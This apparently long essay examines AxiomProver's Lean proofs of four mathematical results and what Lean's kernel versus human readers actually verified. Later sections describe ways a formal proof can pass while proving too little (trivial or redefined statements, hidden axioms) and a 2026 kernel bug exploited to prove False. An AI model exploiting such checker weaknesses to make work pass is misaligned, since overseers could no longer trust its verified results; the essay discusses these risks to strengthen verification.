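The Lean run produced one small improvement. In the task file, people had included both of the conjecture's conditions, that $k$ shares no factor with $n$ and none with $n+1$. AxiomProver kept both in the formal statement, but in solution.lean it put an underscore before their names, which is how Lean users mark an assumption that the proof never uses. Lemma 2.5 is therefore true for every $n$. The rounding argument shows why, since it doesn't depend on common factors. Chen and colleagues credit the system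 with noticing this, which is fair. However, Lean normally warns about unused assumptions, so noticing it may not have required any mathematical insight.

The improvement also helps show that the Lean proof contains less of the conjecture than the July 2026 revision of the paper claims. There, Chen and colleagues describe the formalized identity as "equivalently, the number-theoretic content of Conjecture 1.1", their label for the Chen–Gendron conjecture. But the identity also holds in a case where the conjecture's odd-or-even rule fails, so the two are not equivalent. When $k=9$ and $n=3$, which the conjecture excludes because 3 divides 9, the only pair that counts is $(4,3)$, so $N_9(3)=1$. Lemma 2.5 holds because $F_9(4)-F_9(3)=4-3=1$, but the rule fails because $\lfloor 10/4\rfloor=2$ is even.

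Deriving the conjecture from the identity requires Lemma 2.4, where the conditions on common factors matter. The authors may only have meant to contrast the number theory with the geometry. Later in the same appendix, they say explicitly that they left Lemma 2.4 out of the formalization.

### The July revision and the press accounts

Apart from that phrase, which is not in the February version, Chen and colleagues describe the limits of the Lean proof more carefully in the revision. In its abstract, dated 7 July 2026, they stress that AxiomProver formalized the combinatorial identity and not the geometric results. In the appendix, they print the formal statement and explain its notation so readers can compare it with Lemma 2.5.

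The formalization already had these limits in February. The copy of problem.lean that wal.sh printed that month has the same theorem as the revision, with the same definitions of $N_k(n)$ and $F_k(a)$. Anyone who opened the file then could see that it proved an identity and did not cover the odd-or-even rule.

AxiomProver found the main idea of the proof and produced a Lean proof that the kernel accepted, but people had to check Lemma 2.4 themselves. WIRED reported that AxiomProver had devised the proof and then verified it itself, which most people would take to mean that a computer had checked the whole argument. The overview on wal.sh, which quotes the theorem, also describes all of Axiom's proofs as verified in Lean.

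At least one of those people was probably an outsider. Axiom said that five journals had accepted articles based on AxiomProver's proofs, Axios reported in May 2026, and Chen and colleagues thank a referee for comments in the July revision. The referee could read the part of the number theory that Lean had not checked, which is Lemma 2.4 and its use of the two classical lemmas.

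## Three proofs produced from a written statement

For the other three results, AxiomProver started from a written problem and returned a Lean proof of the whole central theorem. People later used the Lean files to write the proofs printed in the papers, without using AI, so the steps in the printed proofs may differ from AxiomProver's.

### Fel's conjecture: from gaps to an equation

The Hilbert numerator of a numerical semigroup $S$ comes from the infinite series with one term $z^s$ for every $s$ in $S$, known as the Hilbert series. For the generators 3 and 5, this series begins

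$$H(z)=1+z^3+z^5+z^6+z^8+z^9+\dots$$

The missing powers, one for each gap, make up a polynomial of their own, $\Phi(z)=z+z^2+z^4+z^7$. Every whole number is either in $S$ or a gap, so

$$H(z)+\Phi(z)=1+z+z^2+z^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-z}.$$

Now let $P(z)$ be the product of the factors $1-z^d$, one for each generator $d$, and multiply everything by it. The product $H(z)P(z)$ is the Hilbert numerator $Q(z)$. This gives

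$$Q(z)=\frac{P(z)}{1-z}-\Phi(z)P(z).$$

The right side involves only the generators and the gaps, so the equation already relates the same things as Fel's formula. The rest of the proof translates the equation into sums of powers.

Fel's quantities $K_p(S)$ are sums of powers of the exponents in $Q(z)$, suitably scaled. To get them, take $1-Q(z)$ and replace each $z^j$ by $j^n$, keeping its coefficient. Call the resulting number $C_n$. If there are $m$ generators and their product is $D$, then

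$$K_p(S)=\frac{(-1)^m\,p!}{(m+p)!\,D}\,C_{m+p}.$$

For the generators 3 and 5, $1-Q(z)$ is just $z^{15}$, so $C_n=15^n$ and

$$K_p(S)=\frac{15^{p+1}}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

With $p=0$ this gives 15/2, the same 7.5 as before.

### The substitution $z=e^t$

The printed proof gets from exponents to powers by substituting $e^t$ for $z$. The exponential function has the expansion

$$e^{jt}=1+jt+\frac{j^2t^2}{2!}+\frac{j^3t^3}{3!}+\dots$$

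so a term with exponent $j$ turns into a series containing every power of $j$. Each part of the equation then becomes a series in $t$ with recognizable coefficients:

- In $1-Q(e^t)$, the coefficient of $t^n$ is $C_n/n!$ for every $n\ge1$, which leads to $K_p(S)$.
- In $\Phi(e^t)$, it is $G_n(S)/n!$, where $G_n(S)$ is the sum of the $n$-th powers of the gaps.
- $P(e^t)$ equals $(-1)^mD\,t^m A(t)$, where $A(t)$ is the product of the factors $(e^{dt}-1)/(dt)$. The coefficient of $t^n$ in $A(t)$ is $T_n(\sigma)/n!$, by the definition of Fel's polynomials.
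- $P(e^t)/(1-e^t)$ equals $(-1)^{m+1}D\,t^{m-1}B(t)$, where $B(t)=A(t)\cdot t/(e^t-1)$. The coefficient of $t^n$ in $B(t)$ is $2^nT_n(\delta)/n!$.

The last of these accounts for the numbers $\delta_k=(\sigma_k-1)/2^k$ in the conjecture. Each $T_n$ is a polynomial in the power sums $\sigma_k$ of the generators. Dividing $A(t)$ by $(e^t-1)/t$ removes the factor that a generator equal to 1 would contribute, which lowers every $\sigma_k$ by 1. Dividing by $2^k$ only rescales $t$.

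Comparing the coefficients of $t^{m+p}$ on the two sides and canceling the common factor gives Fel's formula. The product $A(t)\,\Phi(e^t)$ gives the formula's sum over $r$, and $B(t)$ gives its last term.

For the generators 3 and 5, the case $p=1$ tests more of the formula than $p=0$ does. The four gaps add up to 14, so the right side is $4\,T_1(\sigma)+14+2\,T_2(\delta)$. Since $T_1(\sigma)$ is 4 and $T_2(\delta)$ is 15/4, this equals 37.5, which matches the left side, $15^2/6$.

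Axiom gives a second example with three generators, 4, 5 and 6. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 7, and the Hilbert numerator is $1-z^{10}-z^{12}+z^{22}$. For $p=0$ the formula gives $4+7=11$, and the numerator also gives $(22^3-10^3-12^3)/720=11$. A person wrote the script that checks the paper's examples. According to Chen and colleagues, AxiomProver neither wrote nor used it.

### How close the Lean proof is to the printed one

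AxiomProver started with the formula and the definitions, and had to work out how to prove the formula and then write the proof in Lean. Axiom says the system generated lemmas about series expansions, products and extracting coefficients. The printed proof uses the same techniques.

Nguyễn (2026), in *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, asked other Lean users about the problem and its proof. Two of them, Adam Topaz and Bryan Wang, worked out which parts of Mathlib solution.lean needs, and both found the same four modules. One covers Bernoulli numbers, which are, up to factorials, the coefficients of $t/(e^t-1)$, the extra factor in $B(t)$. The Lean proof thus probably handles this step much as the paper does, though a list of modules can't show the order of the argument.

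It is less clear how much of the idea came from AxiomProver. Substituting $e^t$ is a standard way to turn exponents into sums of powers. The input also included what Axiom calls the defining properties of $T_n$, and Axiom describes these polynomials as coming from a generating function, a series whose coefficients are the polynomials. If the input file wrote that series with exponentials, it strongly suggested the substitution. AxiomProver would still have had to find the equation linking $Q$ to the gaps and keep track of many factorials and signs.

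### Dead ends: counting by inclusion–exclusion

A square-free number $N$ is a dead end in base 10 if each of the ten numbers $10N,10N+1,\dots,10N+9$ has a square factor larger than 1. The number of dead ends up to $X$ is $cX$ plus a smaller error, and the theorem gives a formula for $c$, which is about $1.317\times10^{-9}$.

Counting failures directly is awkward because a number can have the square factor 4, 9, 25 or any of infinitely many others. It is easier to count the $N$ for which certain extensions are all square-free, and then combine the counts by inclusion–exclusion. Base 2 has only two digits, so there are four counts:

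1. Start with the share of whole numbers $N$ that are square-free, 0.60793.
2. Subtract the share for which $2N$ is square-free too, 0.40528.
3. Subtract the share for which $N$ and $2N+1$ are both square-free, 0.48395.
4. Add back the share for which $N$, $2N$ and $2N+1$ are all square-free, 0.32263, because steps 2 and 3 each removed it.

What remains is 0.04133, which is the one number in 24 mentioned earlier.

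Each of these shares is a product over the primes. In step 3, $N$ must not be a multiple of 4, and $2N+1$ is odd, so it never is. That leaves three of the four possible remainders on division by 4, so the factor for the prime 2 is 3/4. An odd prime $p$ rules out two of the $p^2$ possible remainders on division by $p^2$, one because of $N$ and one because of $2N+1$, so its factor is $1-2/p^2$. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the conditions for different primes are independent, so the factors can be multiplied.

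In base 10 there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ sets of digits and one such product for each. For a set of digits $E$, let $\nu_p(E)$ be the number of remainders modulo $p^2$ that make $N$, or an extension by a digit in $E$, divisible by $p^2$. Then

$$c=\sum_{E}(-1)^{|E|}\prod_{p}\left(1-\frac{\nu_p(E)}{p^2}\right),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of digits in $E$. The same formula works in base $b$, with $2^b$ sets of digits.

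The Chinese remainder theorem deals with finitely many primes at a time, but the formula involves all primes, so the proof must also show that large primes matter little. For primes above a cut-off $y$, the share of numbers $N$ affected is at most about a constant divided by $y$, because the sum of $1/p^2$ over those primes is that small. Letting the cut-off grow slowly with $X$ makes this share tend to zero. In the printed proof, the total error is at most a constant times $X/\sqrt{\log X}$. The problem given to AxiomProver required only an error that becomes negligible compared with $X$, so people may have added the specific rate.

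### Why dead ends are so rare

The random model of Miller and colleagues assumes that each extension has about a 39% chance of having a square factor, independently of the others. This gives a density of $5.218\times10^{-5}$, some 40,000 times too high. But the extensions by 1, 3, 7 and 9 are odd and not divisible by 5, so neither 4 nor 25 can divide them. Such numbers have a square factor only about 16% of the time.

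The failures also mostly require different primes. The ten extensions differ by at most nine, so no square from 49 upwards can divide two of them. When $N$ is square-free, 9 divides exactly one extension. Only 4 can divide more than one. It divides the extensions by 0, 4 and 8 if $N$ is even, and those by 2 and 6 if $N$ is odd.

By a rough estimate, about nine in ten dead ends have 2 as their last digit. If $N$ is even, 4 divides three of its ten one-digit extensions. If $N$ also ends in 2, 25 divides the extension formed by appending 5. The square 9 can divide one more, which leaves five, and each of these must be divisible by the square of a different prime, 7 or larger. Choosing the smallest primes possible uses exactly the first eight, as in the 18-digit example from Miller and colleagues, which ends in 2.

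The competition also makes the formula quicker to evaluate. From the prime 7 onwards, the number of forbidden remainders is 1 plus the number of nonzero digits in $E$, so the 1,024 products involve only ten different products over those primes. In a small slip, the printed appendix gives the series for the calculation only for up to nine forbidden remainders, although the set of all ten digits produces ten. The series also works for ten, and the slip doesn't affect the density. People wrote that appendix, and the task they gave AxiomProver didn't include the decimal.

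### Finding an answer as well as a proof

The input file left the answer blank, so AxiomProver had to put its own formula into the formal statement before it could prove anything. This makes the task harder, but Lean cannot fully check that the formula is a real answer. If someone defined the constant as "the limit of the proportion of dead ends", Lean would accept a proof that the limit exists and that the proportion tends to it, but nobody would have learned the density. A person has to read the formula and decide whether it counts as an answer. An alternating sum of products over primes clearly does, since anyone can calculate a number from it.

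A number theorist would probably need little creativity to find the formula. "None of these ten things happens" suggests inclusion–exclusion, and "these numbers are all square-free" suggests a product over primes. The formula shows most of the route to a proof, so the Lean proof and the printed one very likely agree in outline.

### Partial regularity: what the test asks

The third theorem concerns Bernoulli numbers themselves. They are the fractions $B_n$ in the expansion

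$$\frac{t}{e^t-1}=\sum_{n\ge0}B_n\frac{t^n}{n!}.$$

Apart from $B_1$, those with odd index are all zero. The numerators of $B_2,B_4,B_6$ and $B_8$ are 1 or −1, and the next four fractions are

$$B_{10}=\frac{5}{66},\quad B_{12}=-\frac{691}{2730},\quad B_{14}=\frac{7}{6},\quad B_{16}=-\frac{3617}{510}.$$

Kummer's test for a prime $p$ uses the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers up to $B_{p-3}$, and number theorists expect about 39% of primes to fail it. A theorem about almost all primes therefore has to use a shorter list. The partial test stops at index $\sqrt p/(\log p)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any fixed number above 1/2.

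With $\alpha=0.6$, for instance, the limit for the prime 691 is about 8.5. This prime fails Kummer's full test because it divides the numerator of $B_{12}$, but it passes here because 12 is above the limit. The limit for 3617 is about 17, so the list includes $B_{16}$, and 3617 fails because it divides that numerator.

### Counting the prime factors of one large number

The printed proof combines all the numerators into one large number and bounds how many different primes can divide that number, without examining any prime individually.

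For a fixed $X$, let $m=\sqrt X/(\log X)^\alpha$ be the limit for a prime near $X$. Smaller primes have a smaller limit, except for finitely many very small ones that the constant can absorb. Let $P$ be the product of the numerators, ignoring signs, of all the Bernoulli numbers whose index could matter. Any prime up to $X$ that fails the test divides one of these numerators and therefore divides $P$, so the number of failures is at most the number of different primes dividing $P$.

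For the list up to $B_{16}$, the product is $5\cdot691\cdot7\cdot3617$, so the only primes that can fail because of those eight fractions are 5, 7, 691 and 3617, no matter how many primes one tests.

Two estimates complete the argument. The first is the size of $P$. Euler's formula gives

$$|B_{2k}|=\frac{2\,(2k)!\,\zeta(2k)}{(2\pi)^{2k}},$$

where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, which is close to 1 here. So the logarithm of $|B_{2k}|$ is at most of the order of $k\log k$. A bound on the denominator turns this into a bound on the numerator. Adding up the logarithms over the whole list gives at most a constant times $m^2\log m$ for $\log P$.

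The second estimate is that a number $n$ has at most a constant times $\log n/\log\log n$ different prime factors, because the product of many different primes is very large. For $n=P$, $\log P$ is at most of the order of $m^2\log m$, and $\log\log P$ is at least $\log m$ because $P$ is not too small. The factors of $\log m$ cancel, so the number of failures is at most a constant times $m^2$. By the choice of $m$, this is at most a constant times $X/(\log X)^{2\alpha}$, which is the bound in the theorem.

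The test has a square root because there are about $X/\log X$ primes up to $X$, and the method allows for up to about $m^2$ failures. For most of those primes to remain, $m$ has to be smaller than $\sqrt{X/\log X}$ by a factor that grows with $X$.

The theorem proves a crude bound, and the true number of failures is probably much smaller. Under the usual random model, in which $p$ divides each numerator with probability $1/p$, only about $\sqrt X/(\log X)^{1+\alpha}$ primes up to $X$ would fail.

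### 3,500 lines of Lean

The human authors acknowledge that, at first glance, AxiomProver's proof does not resemble the one in their paper. The file solution.lean has roughly 3,500 lines, and more than 1,000 of them are for proving the von Staudt–Clausen theorem of 1840, which the paper cites without proving. By this theorem, the denominator of $B_{2k}$ is the product of all primes $p$ for which $p-1$ divides $2k$. For $B_{12}$ these primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, and their product is 2730.

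AxiomProver derived the theorem itself during the run, because it needed some control of the denominators and nobody had supplied a lemma for this. Proving a classical theorem of this kind is substantial work for a system given only the final statement. The theorem was not strictly necessary, though, since the argument needs only a rough bound, which simpler facts provide. For example, $2(4^k-1)B_{2k}$ is always a whole number, so the denominator of $B_{2k}$ is below $2\cdot4^k$.

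The two proofs probably differ in another way too. The printed one uses the prime number theorem, which says that there are about $X/\log X$ primes up to $X$, to bound how many prime factors a number can have. Axiom Math also lists the theorem among the tools AxiomProver used, and says the system reused Mathlib's infrastructure for it. But that step can easily be done without the theorem. The product of any $t$ different primes is at least $t!$, the product of the numbers from 1 to $t$, and this gives a bound of the same order.

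The extra experiments make the alternative more plausible. In runs besides the main one, people gave AxiomProver more material, including a Lean project on the prime number theorem that Alex Kontorovich maintains. Chen and colleagues report in the notes to the files that this project "ended up not being needed". If AxiomProver could manage without the theorem when it was available, it may well have done without it in the main run too. Axiom Math's list of tools may describe the printed proof better than it describes the Lean proof.

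### The constant 10

The original theorem allows the constant in the bound to depend on $\alpha$. In one of the extra experiments, AxiomProver improved this result by finding that the constant 10 works for every $\alpha$ above 1/2. The human authors added this to the paper as a remark and posted the Lean proof in a separate folder. AxiomProver did not use the von Staudt–Clausen theorem in that run either, and obtained the facts it needed about denominators another way.

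The improvement is modest, since it adds only a numerical value for the constant. In the printed proof, $\alpha$ affects only the choice of $m$ and how large $X$ must be, so a single constant for all large $X$ could already be obtained from that argument.

An explicit constant also shows how large $X$ must be before the theorem rules out the possibility that every prime fails the test. With the constant 10 and $\alpha=1$, the bound drops below the total number of primes somewhere between $X=6{,}000$ and $X=7{,}000$. With $\alpha=0.6$, where the test covers a longer list, this happens only when $X$ has more than 43,000 digits.

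This proof does not count as part of the main run because people had given the system additional resources. AxiomProver did not find the constant 10 from the original statement alone. The experiment still shows how people and the system worked together. People varied the material, the system returned a stronger statement than the original, and people decided to include it in the paper.

### Comparing the three tasks

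| Result | What the problem specified | What AxiomProver had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | A published formula | A proof |
| Dead ends | A question with the answer left blank | A formula and its proof |
| Partial regularity | A new estimate | A proof by standard methods, including a classical theorem about denominators |

The dead-ends task was the most open-ended of the three, but not necessarily the hardest, because its formula follows from two familiar techniques. The partial regularity task had a fixed target and also used familiar techniques, but AxiomProver had to build far more of the background. Fel's conjecture was the only one of the three that someone outside Axiom had published as an open problem, so it is the best evidence that AxiomProver could prove something people had not yet proved.

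Lean users disagreed about how much that meant. In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Thomas Browning called the announcement "slightly overhyped". He pointed out that only six papers had cited the article containing the conjecture, five by Fel himself and one by Axiom. Timothy Chow replied that a short solution does not show that a problem was easy, since people tend to call a problem easy as soon as they see a short answer. But he also doubted that anyone except Fel had tried this one, and thought there was too little evidence to call it hard or easy.

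Kevin Buzzard, another participant, suggested that anyone who thought the conjecture easy should try to prove it without looking at the published proof. He also said that people now knew an answer they had not known before, a point that does not depend on how hard the conjecture was. That seems right for Fel's conjecture and, as far as anyone has shown, for partial regularity. It does not hold for dead ends, because of Mirsky's 1947 result.

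Part of the argument was about the phrase "theory-building math" in Axiom's announcement. Topaz objected that the Lean proof was very far from theory-building, but he had opened the files for the Chen–Gendron lemma by mistake. After finding the right files, he wrote that the proof was less elementary and "pretty impressive to have been done by AI". He did not take back the objection, and he had no reason to, because the proof introduces no new concept and the definitions that make the conjecture interesting are Fel's.

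Chow thought Axiom's claim might be better understood as one about the ability to handle many known results and concepts together than as one about ingenuity. This fits all three proofs, which depend on choosing suitable known methods and applying them without a mistake. For partial regularity, that took thousands of lines. None of the proofs depends on a surprising trick like the one AxiomProver found for the Chen–Gendron conjecture. The *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* has since published the article on Fel's conjecture by Chen and colleagues, so the lack of a new method evidently did not prevent publication.

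Later in 2026, people gave AxiomProver at least one task with a less definite target. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* describes an October paper by Kenny Lau on the Collatz conjecture, the unproved claim that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ by $3n+1$ leads from any positive integer to 1. Lech Mazur had shown that a positive proportion of starting values reach 1 quickly. People asked AxiomProver to formalize and improve his work, and it produced an explicit lower bound for the proportion. In February, only the extra experiments on partial regularity had similarly led to a better theorem than the one people had written down.

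## What Lean checked and what people had to check

Lean's kernel accepted all four formal proofs, so each theorem follows from the definitions in its file. This check doesn't establish that a theorem is new, as Mirsky's 1947 note showed for the dead ends, and it doesn't cover the steps that people left in ordinary prose. It also doesn't establish that the formal statements match the informal ones, which matters more than usual here because AxiomProver wrote the formal statements as well as the proofs.

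### Wrong statements that are still true

Many formal statements that misstate the intended theorem are false, so nobody can prove them. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge3$. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile the statement, but it has no valid proof.

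The same protection applies to Fel's conjecture. In the printed paper, Chen and colleagues define one of the alternating sums of powers with the wrong sign. For the generators 3 and 5, the definition gives $-15^n$, but their worked example correctly has $15^n$. If AxiomProver had put the wrong sign into problem.lean and changed nothing else, the two sides of Fel's formula would have had opposite signs, and the theorem would have been unprovable.

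The mistakes to worry about are those that leave a formal statement true but much too easy to prove. In the theorem on primes, the order of the quantifiers matters. For every $\alpha$ there must be a constant $C$ such that the bound holds for all large $X$. If the formal statement instead let $C$ depend on $X$, it would be trivial, because there are only finitely many primes up to $X$ and a big enough $C$ always works. The length of the proof is some reassurance, since a trivial statement would not normally need 3,500 lines, but reading the statement is a better test.

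Definitions can hide the same problem. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, posted a two-line file that redefines the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles and passes the usual check for extra axioms, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. So a person has to read the statement and everything it depends on.

### The Chen–Gendron statement, line by line

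In the July 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues print the formal statement of Lemma 2.5, the identity $N_k(n)=F_k(n+1)-F_k(n)$. It's short enough to read in full. The definition of $N_k(n)$, the number of pairs, begins like this:

```
def countingFunctionN (k n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  let m := (k - 1) / 2
```

The first line introduces a function that takes two natural numbers and returns a natural number. The second sets $m=(k-1)/2$, as in the paper. On natural numbers, Lean's division rounds down, so 7 / 2 is 3, and its subtraction stops at zero, so 2 - 5 is 0. Neither convention changes the value of $m$, because the theorem assumes that $k$ is odd and at least 3.

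The function then needs a set of candidate pairs:

```
Finset.Icc 1 m ×ˢ Finset.Icc 1 m
```

`Finset.Icc 1 m` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to $m$, including both ends, and the sign `×ˢ` forms all pairs from two such sets. The condition on a pair `p`, with entries `p.1` and `p.2`, is:

```
m + 1 ≤ p.1 + p.2 ∧ p.2 % k = (n * p.1) % k
```

The sign `∧` means "and", and `%` gives the remainder on division. The two halves are therefore the paper's conditions $b_1+b_2\ge m+1$ and $b_2\equiv nb_1 \pmod k$. `Finset.filter` keeps the pairs that satisfy both, and `Finset.card` counts them.

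The second definition, `floorSumF`, is the sum of rounded fractions, $F_k(a)$. It takes `k` and `a`, sets `m` in the same way as before, and adds up this expression for every `i` from 1 to `m`:

```
(a * i + m) / k
```

Here the rounding does matter. The paper puts floor brackets around each fraction, and the code omits them because Lean's division on natural numbers rounds down. For $k=7$ and $a=3$, the fractions are 6/7, 9/7 and 12/7, and Lean calculates 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which agrees with the paper. If the variables were real numbers, the total would be 27/7, and the theorem would be about a different function.

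The theorem itself assumes that `k` is odd and at least 3, plus the two conditions on common factors that the proof never uses. Its conclusion is:

```
(countingFunctionN k n : ℤ) =
  (floorSumF k (n + 1) : ℤ) - (floorSumF k n : ℤ)
```

Each `: ℤ` converts a natural number into an integer, so that the subtraction can go below zero. Chen and colleagues explain that without this conversion Lean would replace any negative difference with 0. The difference is never negative here, because no term of $F_k(a)$ gets smaller when $a$ increases, but the conversion saves the reader from having to work that out.

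In the paper, $n$ can be any integer, but the Lean theorem covers only natural numbers. A person can extend it to negative $n$ with a one-line argument. Adding $k$ to $n$ leaves $N_k(n)$ unchanged and raises both $F_k(n+1)$ and $F_k(n)$ by $(k^2-1)/8$, so a negative $n$ can always be replaced with a positive one. Chen and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the formal statement "precisely" the identity in Lemma 2.5, but this does not affect the result.

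### Gaps, axioms and AXLE

Lean users can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. They can also declare any statement as an axiom. Either could be hard to spot in a long file, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a `sorry` anywhere in the proof appears in that list.

For the Chen–Gendron lemma, Chen and colleagues report that solution.lean compiles under Lean 4.26.0, that the main theorem has no `sorry`, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms:

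- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects by an equivalence, related objects become equal.

Ordinary mathematics in Mathlib uses these all the time, so their presence is no cause for concern.

Chen and colleagues ran the checks with AXLE, a free Lean toolkit made by Axiom. They also used it to confirm that solution.lean proves the statement in problem.lean, and not a slightly different theorem under the same name. But AxiomProver wrote both files, so if it had misstated the problem, the files could agree and both be wrong.

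The papers on Fel's conjecture and on primes give less detail. Each describes its Lean proof as complete, but neither prints the formal statement or lists the axioms, so readers have to open the files to see them.

### The independent comparator

The organization that maintains Lean offers its own tool for the same job, called *Comparator*. It takes a trusted "challenge" file, which states a theorem without proving it, and a "solution" file from someone who may be careless or dishonest. It builds each file in a sandbox, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles. It then checks that the theorem and all the definitions it uses are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

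All this assumes that the challenge file is trustworthy. In a competition, the organizers write that file, but in Axiom's February runs the equivalent would be problem.lean, which AxiomProver wrote. Comparator, a tool from outside the company, could replace AXLE, but someone would still have to read problem.lean first.

In challenges like the dead-ends problem, the solver supplies the answer. According to Comparator's documentation, another checker, possibly a person, must always look at that answer. If Comparator were run on Axiom's files, it would treat AxiomProver's formula as part of the question, because the formula is already in problem.lean.

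Axiom Math's *comparator*, a page of the AXLE documentation, describes Comparator, an outside tool, as slower and more thorough than AXLE's own check. At that time AXLE could run it only with Lean 4.21.0, but the February files use 4.26.0. The notes that Chen and colleagues posted with the dead-ends files include no Comparator commands, while the files for Axiom Math's May 2026 paper, *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, include one for each of six conjectures.

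### What outsiders have checked

The Xena Project proposes four questions about AI-written Lean before believing that it proves a paper's result. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does the proof use only the expected axioms? Does a second, independently written kernel also accept the proof?

Most claims probably go wrong on the first question. Xena Project found that for about 38 of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did. The Chen–Gendron files are a milder case, since they contain a lemma and not the conjecture. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website checked its own 26 Lean files against the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Two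 files also no longer compiled under the newest Lean, which is a good reason to record the version, as Axiom did.

Axiom's February statements are relatively easy to check. For Axiom's later theorem on finite simple groups, Xena Project estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the statement, and reports having met no one who claimed to have checked them carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, because a mistake in the definitions could have made the statement false in many ways, and so unprovable. The Chen–Gendron statement takes only two short definitions, so people can check it directly.

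*Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formal mathematics maintained by AI, lists the Fel files among the archive's imported projects. Like the wal.sh rebuild and the Lean users' discussion of Fel's conjecture, this is a sign of outside interest in the February files. The import is evidence that the code can be reused, but it doesn't mean that a person compared the Lean statement with Fel's. Nobody outside Axiom appears to have published answers to all four questions for any of the four results.

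### The kernel bug of July 2026

Everything above depends on the kernel working correctly, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help and containing no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), gives the main account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

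The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. It is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nesting by generating a helper type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its building rules used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. A carefully chosen invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`.

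Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger this bug, because Lean checks such parameters before they reach the kernel. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly. Comparator didn't protect against this, according to the release notes for the fix (Lean, 2026). Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also accepted Kumar's proof in a version that was a week out of date. That version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs.

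Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second kernels. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past the main one. He compared a second kernel to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura answered that the attack had needed two different bugs in two programs. He soon got some support when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of those in the first batch. But nanoda missed at least one later on. A second kernel makes an error less likely but doesn't rule one out, since the August release notes from Lean (2026) describe another false proof that both kernels accepted.

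Lean 4.26.0 is older than the fix for the bug, so the kernel that first accepted Axiom's files was probably vulnerable. Still, it is very unlikely that any of the four proofs depended on the bug. The Chen–Gendron theorem concerns finite sets, remainders and sums, and neither its statement nor its known proof steps call for an unusual inductive type. An AI system would also have had to find the bug and choose to exploit it. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean and helped to fix this bug, wrote in December in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless someone asked it to.

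People also wrote out a proof of each result in ordinary mathematics, which readers can follow without relying on Lean or its kernel. Mirsky had the result on dead ends decades before Lean existed. The files for the theorem on primes now use a version of Lean released after the July fix.

Anyone who still has doubts can use a command in Lean 4.35.0, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with four additional kernels (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Files still on Lean 4.26.0 would need updating before the command could check them.

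### What each result rests on

| Result | Lean's kernel | Human reading | Cited literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Lemma 2.5, for natural numbers $n$ | The match with the paper; Lemma 2.4; the step from the two lemmas to the conjecture | The Gauss–Schering and Eisenstein lemmas; Chen and Gendron's geometry |
| Fel's conjecture | The whole formula, for the definitions in the file | Whether those definitions agree with Fel's | Fel's earlier results linking $K_p(S)$ to syzygies |
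| Dead ends | The density formula in every base | Whether the formula counts as an answer; the explicit error rate; the decimal values | Nothing beyond textbook number theory |
| Partial regularity | The bound on exceptional primes; in separate files, the constant 10 | The match with the paper; the arguments for the corollaries | Herbrand–Ribet, Leopoldt, Mazur–Wiles and results in K-theory |

The theorem on primes leaves the most to the literature. From the bound that Lean checked, Chen and colleagues derive consequences for $p$-adic L-functions (versions of functions like the Riemann zeta function that take values in a number system built around $p$), for modular forms and for the K-groups of the integers. Lean checked none of these derivations, and one of them is odd. The paper lists the congruence

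$$\sum_{a=1}^{p-1}a^{2k}\equiv pB_{2k}\pmod{p^2}$$

as a consequence for almost all primes, with $2k$ in the range of the partial test. But this is a textbook fact for every prime $p\ge5$ and every even index from 2 to $p-3$, whether or not $p$ passes the test. The congruence is correct, but it doesn't need the new theorem.

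## Writing the papers and naming the authors

In all four papers, the authors state that they wrote the text without AI after AxiomProver had produced its solution. Outsiders cannot check this but have no obvious reason to doubt it. The authors had to do more than put the Lean code into words, and they added much of the material that makes the results interesting to other mathematicians.

### From Lean to prose

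In the paper on primes, Chen and colleagues explain why writing an article from Lean files "is not a matter of reformatting". A Lean file spells out every routine step, such as converting a whole number into a real number or splitting off a special case. It also tends to follow the lemmas available in Mathlib, which may not be the best way to explain the theorem. The writers have to work out the ideas behind the code and retell them, leaving out what a trained reader can fill in.

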